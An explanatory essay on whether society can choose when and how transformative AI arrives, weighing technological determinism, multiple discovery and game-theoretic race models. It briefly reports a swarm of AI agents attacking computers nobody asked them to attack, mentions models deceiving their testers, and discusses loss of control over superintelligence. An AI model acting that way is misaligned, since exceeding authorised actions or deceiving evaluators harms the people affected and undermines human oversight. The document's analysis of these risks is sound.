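# Whether society can choose how transformative AI arrives

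## What it would mean to have a choice about AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about how much say anyone has in the matter. Some think it will come whatever governments, companies or voters decide. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, expressed that view in 2019 when he said, "Technology happens because it is possible." The start-up Mechanize has since defended a stricter version in an essay. In the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely rejects Altman's claim, arguing that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before.

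Both sides talk about choice without saying what would count as one, and they often have different technologies in mind, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Terms, and where AI stands in December 2026

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea of transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI system could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly human cost. Or it could drive the transition itself, as very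 advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

The definition identifies transformative AI by its effects. This is a weakness when asking whether society has a choice, because people may not be sure the technology has arrived until its effects are well under way. It is also not obvious how large the effects must be to qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

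Superintelligence is defined by its ability, which far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as a whole, but remains poor at much else. The word is now ambiguous in official American usage. Federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since a White House order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the old one, including ordinary chatbots.

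A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models of its time. On the day of that order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safeguards with President Trump, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apart from Nvidia, which mainly supplies the chips, the signatories are a fair list of the American companies that might qualify as frontier developers.

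Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers are more sceptical, pointing to the gap between coding agents that human engineers organise, direct and check, and a system that really improves itself.

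As of December 2026, AI does a large part of the work of building AI. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later the figure was 12 hours. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, though Anthropic still found it well behind people at deciding what to work on. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes that as the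 best evidence that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so by Karnofsky's rough definition transformative AI is still to come.

### Whether, when, and in what form

People who call transformative AI "inevitable" may be talking about whether it arrives, when it arrives, or what form it takes and who controls it. People who don't separate these questions accuse each other of contradictions that aren't there.

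In January 2026 Amodei called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) covered. In September he asked the industry to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and also that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. One can disagree with each of these positions, but they are consistent. He treats whether transformative AI arrives as more or less settled, when it arrives as partly open, and how it arrives as open enough that he founded a company to influence it.

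Others think society can still choose whether AI arrives, at least for superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for an outright international ban. *Keep the Future Human* calls for hard global limits that hold AI's general ability at about the human level. Such limits would rule out superintelligence but allow a great deal of other AI, quite possibly including AI that transforms the economy, so any question about whether AI arrives has to specify which kind.

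An essay in Prospect identifies several decisions about the form of AI that people tend to overlook when they call the future inevitable. Developers can aim for general intelligence or tools for people to use, automate human tasks or extend what humans can do, and build all-purpose or specialised models. An essay for the Hoover Institution accepts that AI is already widely used and argues that the open question is what uses people design for it. Control is part of form too. Altman wrote in November 2026 that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should constrain progress, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. If he means it, his position on control also partly settles the question of timing.

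The questions also overlap in other ways. A long enough delay is hard to tell from a refusal, and a delay matters mostly for what people do with it. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two now, spent on getting AI systems to reliably do what their makers intend, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. On that reasoning, the case for delaying AI rests almost entirely on using the time to change the form it takes.

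### Four conditions of a meaningful choice

Society has a meaningful choice about AI only if several outcomes are achievable, actors can select among them and have enough time and knowledge to do so, and the differences between the outcomes last. If any of these conditions is missing, society has a choice in name only.

An outcome is not reachable just because people can imagine it. If two countries racing towards superintelligence are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both went slowly. They cannot reach that outcome unless something from outside, such as an enforceable treaty, changes their incentives. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great enough, a country whose rival holds back may do best by holding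 back too. Then both going slowly and both rushing are stable outcomes, and the first condition is met.

Having a choice also requires someone who is able to make it. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump and Xi Jinping both rejected the idea, by Alberto's account. The executives could not bring about a slowdown just by agreeing to one, partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. TheZvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo's remark that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. The companies therefore lacked the ability to choose a slowdown. It is less clear that society lacked the ability to choose, since the two governments exercised it when they rejected the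 idea.

Time and knowledge have to be there together, and with new technologies they tend not to be. The standard name for this is the Collingridge dilemma: the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies it to American law. In 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to bring risks from biological weapons and from systems acting on their own, but could not say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were plainly there, and Congress can take several years to act. Legislators had time without knowledge and then knowledge without time. (The account also justifies the lighter transparency laws that Anthropic favoured in the earlier period, which is a reason to read it with some care.)

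The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a frontier developer decides on principle not to train its next model, and a rival trains an equivalent one four months later. The developer made a real decision, and it may have cost a fortune, but five years later the world could look just as it would have anyway. Carlsmith makes the related point that a company that uses up its lead to work on safety has only as much time as that lead gives it. A short delay can still have lasting effects, for instance if researchers learn in those four months how to catch a model deceiving its testers and every developer adopts the method.

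The question about AI is whether a different decision, had someone made it, would have led to a different result. This does not depend on free will in the philosopher's sense, which is about whether anyone could ever have decided otherwise, given the state of the world and the laws of nature. Similarly, whether a ship's rudder works does not depend on whether physics fixed the helmsman's every movement in advance. Some critics in the AI debate use "free will" in a political sense, to express a worry about who holds power. In a passage that TheZvi quotes, Axios reports their warning that surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI would be a slippery slope to "forfeiting free will".

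Society may be able to stop an AI model that no individual could, just as an electorate decides an election that no single voter can. If an engineer resigns from a frontier developer, colleagues will finish the next model, but this does not show that collective action would also fail. Amodei's September plan separates measures by who must act. A company can let outside evaluators into its offices on its own. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress need the whole industry, with government help, and global measures need rival states to take part. Individuals matter mostly by influencing these larger groups. Alberto credits one researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and the post announcing it, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

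The opposite error, just as common, is to conclude that people can collectively steer AI because people make it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who spoke to the Carnegie Council, holds that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits, and Lovely argues much the same. This is hard to dispute as a description of where technology comes from, but deliberate decisions can still add up to an outcome nobody chose, as when drivers each decide to take the car and together cause a traffic jam.

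### Steerable and unsteerable arrival

Suppose that a frontier developer discovers one spring that its newest model can run most of the company's research without help.

In a steerable arrival, outside evaluators working in the company's offices see the results within days. A public authority has staff who understand them and the legal power to hold back the next model, at this company and at its competitors. Rival states have some means of checking on one another. The authority orders a delay. Researchers use it to repair faults they had been putting off, while legislators argue about which decisions should stay with people. Transformative AI comes two years later than it might have, under rules its makers would not have written. If the authority had allowed the model instead, events would have gone differently. A steerable arrival can still be fast, and it can be unsafe if people steer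 badly.

Now suppose the discovery is the same but the arrival can't be steered. By the time the managers are sure of the discovery, the model has produced its successor. Officials find out from the newspapers, and a parliamentary committee takes evidence about a system two generations old. The company considers holding back, but a competitor is a few weeks behind and a foreign government has already said that it won't stop. Everyone involved is still making decisions, but no decision changes the outcome.

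Real cases will fall between the two, and within a single case society can have a choice about one question but not another. For example, it may be too late to prevent widespread use of AI but still quite possible to decide who controls it.

The unsteerable story above combines three problems that can also occur separately, and one of them is speed. Governments need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. If AI changes faster than that, even a well-informed and united government will be responding to a situation that has already passed. Forecasters model the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Anthropic compares three possible futures partly by how much time they leave governments to adapt. Governments would have the most time if progress stalled and today's AI merely spread, but the company thinks this is unlikely.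 It expects far less time to prepare if AI-assisted research keeps compounding, or if AI comes to improve itself.

Society can notice a change too late even when it happens gradually. An agency might hand over one routine task, then the decision that depended on it, and after some years nobody on the staff remembers how to do either. Each step looks small and sensible. Engineers and historians call a technology entrenched when it is so embedded that changing it is very difficult. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that a point is approaching when key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore describes to Hedges a push to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. She thinks there is still time to change course, and takes some hope from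 the building of data centres because it makes visible an infrastructure that people were already supporting without seeing it.

Another obstacle is competition that nobody can leave. The actors may have plenty of time and see the danger clearly, yet continue because each expects the others to. In September, Trump said of the contest with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser," according to IANS. The remedy has to change what each side expects of the other, and neither better monitoring nor faster legislation in one country would do that. If Carlsmith is right that holding back can be the best reply to a rival who holds back, then expecting the rival to race is itself one of the causes of the race. A government convinced that its rival will never slow down has a reason to rush, and its rushing gives the rival the same reason.

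## Whether inventions are bound to be made

A race between rivals is one reason to think that nobody can change the course of AI. An older reason, which does not depend on rivalry, is the view that once people have the knowledge and materials for a useful invention, somebody will make it, and it matters little who. This view belongs to technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it.

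The founders of Mechanize, whose business is automating jobs, have applied it to AI more boldly than most. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. (They end by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.)

### The argument, step by step

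Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions form a "tech tree", whose shape people discover rather than design.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical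 design the same day. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Societies that have never met also develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on a grid, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw an analogy to vertebrates, which evolved camera-like eyes very similar to those that octopuses and their relatives evolved separately.

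A society might still decline to make something it knows how to make. Barnett and colleagues answer that refusal fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute. They use this condition to set aside nuclear power and human cloning as counterexamples. In their view, AI that replaces workers meets the condition. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They apply the same reasoning to nearly every job and conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

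The Cosmos Institute calls this doctrine "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. That is a fair complaint about how people use the argument, but the argument could still be sound.

Barnett and colleagues expect people to end up with much the same technologies whatever anyone chooses, developed in a similar order and by similar means. If they are right, society can't choose whether transformative AI comes or what form it takes. But they concede that bans and regulation can delay a technology, so society could still have at least some control over when it arrives.

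### A century of scholarship

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases, according to the technology writer Kelly (2010). Kelly infers from these cases that inventors are nearly interchangeable.

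In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same finding at about the same time, was the normal case, and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. Scholars had previously treated multiple discovery as a curiosity. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had already been pointing out multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

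In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) thought that technology has to develop in a fixed order, with the hand-mill coming before the steam-mill, the steam-mill before the hydroelectric plant, and electricity before nuclear power. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps (nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom) and scientists' willingness to predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. He added that this did not amount to proof.

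Heilbroner also explained why inventions should follow an order. A society needs both the knowledge and industries good enough to use it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

His determinism came with conditions that Barnett and colleagues leave out. The sequence held only for societies that set out to develop productive technology, and many had not. Rewards and public policy also influenced where technology advanced. Interchangeable parts, for example, were easier to invent than to bring into use. They appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They did catch on in America, which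 had government support and high wages.

Heilbroner described the effect of machines on society as "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. He expected the computer to give rise to technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether they would work for capitalists or communist officials. He concluded that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which technical change was unrestrained and the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, weak public control is part of what makes technology's path look fixed.

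The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, funding one field over another changes which capabilities come sooner, but the neglected ones still arrive eventually. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is too hard to develop however long people try, or if people never develop it even though research continues elsewhere.

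The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so two very different designs that can do the same things both satisfy it. It includes no dates, so someone could accept all of it and still think that society has decades to decide what kind of AI to build. It also depends on development continuing, which is something else people might decide.

### What simultaneous inventors can prove

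Lists of multiple discoveries can show that inventors often duplicate one another, but not how often everyone missed an invention that was possible at the time. The lists include only things that somebody discovered, so an invention that was possible in 1850 but that nobody has ever thought of would not appear on them.

In a simple model, many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, and on average μ of them succeed. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that nobody succeeds is e^(−μ). If μ is 1, about 26% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37% have one and 37% have none. If μ is 3, 80% have two or more and only 5% have none. Either value would produce a long list of multiples, but when μ is 1, more than a third of possible discoveries are not made, at least in that round of trying.

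Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get beyond hand-made lists. They used more than 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that had displaced the work they built on, as light bulbs displaced candles. Their measure, the disruption index, divides later papers into those that cite only the new paper (Nᵢ), those that cite both the new paper and its references (Nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (Nₖ):

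D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If 70 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite only the older work and 10 cite both, D is 0.6. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 with D above 0.2. When several of these papers had displaced the same older paper, the researchers counted them as one multiple discovery.

They found many such groups, but the sizes did not fit the Poisson model Merton had used. A few groups were very large and most were small. The same pattern appeared in Merton's cases, in Simonton's and in a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

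The data support a weaker claim. A very uneven distribution suggests that researchers crowd around some problems, and for any given average number of researchers per problem, crowding leaves more of the other problems with nobody working on them. The index is also fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that one missing citation can move a paper's score from −1 to 1, and that the index can miss a simultaneous discovery if one discoverer cites another. So the count of multiples may well be too low. But it may also include papers that displaced the same predecessor without finding the same thing, or without finding it independently. Li and colleagues present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, although James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray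 results before they finished their model.

According to the historian of science Brooke, Merton answered the objection that some discoveries are made only once by pointing to how much scientists care about being first. They worry because they expect others to be close behind, so on this view most single discoveries would have been made by others too if the first discoverer hadn't published. This is plausible for crowded fields, but it is hard to test as a general rule, because discoveries made by two people confirm it and those made by one can be explained as races that ended early.

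The case of the physicist Henry Cavendish is closer to an experiment, because he left many discoveries unpublished and other people made them again without knowing of his work. Merton used the case to show that science did not depend on individual genius, but it also shows how long rediscovery can take. In the early 1770s, Cavendish worked out how electrical force weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785. Cavendish also found a version of Ohm's law more than 40 years before Georg Ohm did. Few people studied electricity then, while thousands now work on AI, so a modern gap would probably be far shorter.

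Near-simultaneous inventors also tend to have much in common. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and came to the telephone through the same telegraph technology. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, at a time when better generators were making large electric currents affordable. Neither inventor in either pair copied the other, but the two were not independent tests of whether the invention was bound to be made, because a different course of history in the nineteenth century would have affected them both.

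How much this matters depends on the question. The telephone is a good precedent for whether another frontier developer would build much the same model if one stopped, because the developers share a culture, reading the same papers and buying similar chips. But it provides almost no evidence about whether a whole society, or several acting together, could have taken another path, because the same society produced both of the telephone's inventors.

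### Societies that took other paths

Evidence about whole societies has to come from places that had little or no contact with each other, and there are few of them. Most of Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged techniques for so long that they count as roughly one trial. Spain, for example, got zero from India through the Arab world, and paper and gunpowder had come from China. The Americas are the second large trial.

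Those two trials did produce many of the same things, including farming, cities, writing and metalworking. They differed in order and timing, which Barnett and colleagues also claim are roughly fixed. The peoples of Mexico made wheeled figurines but did not use wheels for transport. A determinist has a good explanation for this, the lack of draught animals, but it makes the path depend on local circumstances. In 1519 the Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs had none of these. The gap looks small on a scale of 10,000 years, but it determined who conquered whom.

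Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that societies have taken more varied paths than determinists allow. Cahokia, a large settlement in what is now Illinois, had a complex, hierarchical society but no writing. Pacific islanders navigated using charts made from sticks. The Khitan, who ruled an empire in northern China, had an unusual dual system of government. In Neolithic Britain, people living at subsistence level built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza.

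Determinists have replied that such cases are frivolous, that local materials and needs explain them, or that they were dead ends. Maas focuses on another reply, that these were not real technological civilisations and so we can learn little from them. He asks what would make a civilisation real. If the test is having stone monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on these things. This objection applies to much of the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues picked two empires that resemble each other, and a sample that included Cahokia would look less uniform.

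Maas thinks the better test is whether a society's technology led towards the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about what caused it. The choices that mattered were about mining if cheap coal was decisive, or about printing if the printing press was. If the main requirement was a long period without war or invasion, many societies may have been on workable paths but had bad luck. Most farming states, including some very advanced ones, never industrialised on their own, so failing to do so can't be what distinguishes the odd cases.

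Maas makes a good case for considering the evidence, though it does little to weaken the long-run claim. Stick charts and government without writing show that people can meet the same need in different ways, but nobody has found a society that reached industrial power by a wholly different route. That is only weak evidence for determinism, however, because industrialisation began once and spread largely by imitation.

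The history of movable type offers evidence for both sides. Printers in China used it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and casting and sorting them was laborious. In Europe, with a small alphabet, printing spread quickly and changed religion, science and politics. Determinists can rightly say that printing eventually spread around the world and that computers now set Chinese type with ease. But printing's worldwide spread came after a delay of about 400 years, and a delay that long matters when predicting what will happen to AI within a working lifetime.

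### Long periods and short ones

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025 he separated several ideas that people put under that name:

- Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, described technology as a force with its own momentum, which carries people along.
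- Technological politics is the view that people build their aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- Technological momentum means that a system becomes hard to change once people have invested in it, as when a city spreads out around the car.
- Winner also worried that societies drift on unintended consequences, so that neither a fixed path nor anyone's choice decides where they end up.

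If momentum is the main force, early decisions about AI matter enormously and late ones hardly at all. If technological politics is right, designers and their employers have a great deal of control. Of these ideas, only the claim that technology develops by its own logic supports Barnett and colleagues. A later generation of scholars, the social constructivists, attacked that claim by studying particular inventions. They found people arguing over rival designs, with no settled idea of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should look like.

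Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale they study. Those who study individual decisions tend to find that people and ideas matter, while those who study centuries tend to find regular trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right, just as wind and thrown stones explain ripples on the sea while the moon explains the tides. He attributes the long-term trends to military and economic competition between societies.

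Most decisions people now face about AI are at the small end of that scale, involving the next few years, a handful of companies and two or three governments. Determinism could be correct over centuries and still be almost no help in predicting whether a particular model appears in 2027 or 2032.

This reassurance has limits. Dafoe suspects that historians overstate how far early choices lock in a technology, and he doubts that more investment would have made electric cars succeed much earlier than they did. He also applies the point to neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. The main ideas for training them existed long before they had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was likely to find out what those ideas could do. On this account, the price of computing determines roughly when the breakthrough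 happens. But that price has fallen because people paid for chip factories, so this is one place where the tech tree depends on identifiable decisions.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy comes to a similar view by another route. He starts from a thought experiment of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. New technologies are partly combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows fast: 100 components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. People explore only some of these, rather haphazardly, and a technology with an early lead tends to attract more investment and stay ahead. This suggests that a rerun of history could produce different technologies. But it might still produce similar ones, because most combinations may be useless, there may be many routes to the same regularities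 of nature, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that policy can probably do much to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major types will tend to appear eventually.

Some critics of Barnett and colleagues argue that influence over history is very unevenly spread, and that a few moments decide what happens for generations. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, nuclear war might have followed. Although Dafoe is interested in large trends, he agrees that much depends on the character and ideas of key individuals at such moments, and gives this as a reason for working inside an AI company.

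The determinist can reply that Petrov did not change the order in which people discover things. But Bostrom's conjecture holds only if development doesn't effectively cease, and a nuclear war is one of the few events that might stop it. Petrov's decision is therefore a good objection to the claim that the future is already determined, but not to the claim that continued research leads to AI. It also shows that a choice can be decisive just by averting disaster, without affecting what a surviving civilisation later invents.

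### From invention to the replacement of labour

Even if Clancy and Bostrom are right and AI able to do any human job will eventually exist, that doesn't mean companies must use it to replace people in every job. The conjecture is about obtaining a capability, so Barnett and colleagues need a further claim about how it will be used. Their evidence for that claim is the cleaning robots.

The example shows that a robot working alone removes a limit that a better vacuum leaves in place. It assumes that robots will be cheap enough, that customers care only about having a clean room, and that the law allows robots to do the work. These assumptions may well hold for cleaning rooms, but they apply less clearly to judges, nurses or members of parliament, because people partly want a human being who answers for the decision. Heilbroner pointed out that few people buy labour-saving machinery where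 labour is cheap and plentiful. Governments set or influence wages, taxes and liability rules, which affect whether such machinery is worth buying.

Barnett and colleagues would say that a country which protects human jobs will fall behind one that doesn't. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition, and the examples of Hall and Héroult and of the Aztecs are not evidence for it. Given the history of invention, someone will probably learn how to build such AI if research continues. Whether and how people then use it depends on the pressures they are under.

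### Two proofs on one day

A recent coincidence in mathematics seems to support the view that inventions are bound to be made. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid with 13 rows and 13 columns, each is made up of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for computing the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Computer scientists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of formulas that people can compute efficiently and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent.

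The VP ≠ VNP conjecture had been open for 47 years when Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of Claude on 23 November 2026. OpenAI released its own about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the companies worked independently and that each supplied a version that a computer can check line by line. A near-coincidence had also occurred in September. According to The Next Web, OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations while Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted preprints on closely related problems.

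This fits the picture of prerequisites well. Strong AI was what had been missing, and the two companies that had it both found the proof. If Anthropic had withheld its paper, the proof might have come out only six hours later. That is discouraging for a single developer wondering whether its own restraint would make a lasting difference.

The two proofs were published six hours apart, but they may have been completed further apart. As Merton's point about priority implies, a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish once its rival does. The two companies are also much less isolated from each other than the Aztecs and the Spanish were, since they train similar kinds of model on much of the same mathematics and choose from the same short list of famous problems.

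Separate groups can also converge more easily on a theorem than on other kinds of invention. Because VP ≠ VNP is true, no company could have proved the opposite, whatever its customers wanted. Even so, the two proofs differ in approach and in some of their parts. Companies building an AI system have much more to decide, including what it may refuse to do and who can switch it off, and no proof requires them to make the same choices.

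The coincidence also doesn't show what would have happened if neither company had built such models. Mathematicians had gone 47 years without solving the problem, and might have needed many more. A rule that kept both companies from building models that strong would probably have delayed both proofs.

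## Competition, and the claim that someone else will build it

A rule that stops two companies doesn't stop a third outside its reach. Many people who would like AI to arrive later keep building it because they expect that such a company, or a foreign government, would build it anyway. If they are right, developers could all want restraint and still be unable to achieve it. Society would then lack a meaningful choice, whether or not inventions come in a fixed order.

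### How rivalry selects technologies

Allan Dafoe calls his account of this pressure military-economic adaptationism. When one of several neighboring societies adopts a technology that makes it much richer or better armed, the others can adopt it too or refuse. Those that refuse lose trade and influence, and in the worst case their independence, so after a few generations most of the remaining societies have the technology, even if none of them wanted this outcome. On a large enough scale, technology seems to follow a fixed path because competition forces societies that leave it to return or eliminates them.

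Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory in which societies select technologies under many kinds of pressure, including their own tastes and politics. Rivalry matters most when it is fierce and the technology can decide who wins, whereas an island society with no enemies can keep using its old ploughs for as long as people like them.

The theory also assumes that a technology helps whoever adopts it, but superintelligence might not. If its makers lost control of it, they would suffer along with everyone else. Other societies normally learn from a neighbour's ruinous mistake, but they couldn't learn from one that killed them too. So competition pushes countries towards superintelligence only to the extent that they expect the winner to benefit.

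### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no player could do better by changing only its own decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is that both rush. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to wait for the stag if he expects the other to wait, and to chase a hare if he expects the other to chase one. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are therefore both stable, though both hunters would rather have the stag.

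Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The home country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it rushes alone, and at 60% if its rival rushes alone, because it thinks the rival is less careful. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%.

To see which game this is, suppose the home country values a world order it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7, one led by the rival at 0.4, and extinction at 0. Multiplying these values by the chance of avoiding extinction gives the home country an expected 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if both go slowly, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if it rushes alone, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the rival rushes alone. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first and the risk is the winner's, so the home country can expect the average of the last two figures, 0.33. The table repeats the calculation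 with lower risks from rushing.

| Outcome | Risks of 50% and 60% | Risks of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Home country rushes alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rival rushes alone | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Both rush | 0.33 | 0.54 |

With the higher risks, a country does better to go slowly if its rival goes slowly (0.63 against 0.50) and to rush if its rival rushes (0.33 against 0.16). If the rival reasons the same way, this is a stag hunt. With the lower risks, a country does better to rush whether its rival goes slowly (0.80 against 0.63) or rushes (0.54 against 0.28). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would still prefer going slowly together to rushing together.

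The rivalry is equally bitter in both columns, which differ only in how dangerous the countries think it is to rush. If each country still thinks its rival is ten percentage points riskier than itself, the game changes when a country puts the risk from its own rushing at 37%. Two governments could therefore agree about everything else and be in different games because their advisers read the technical evidence differently.

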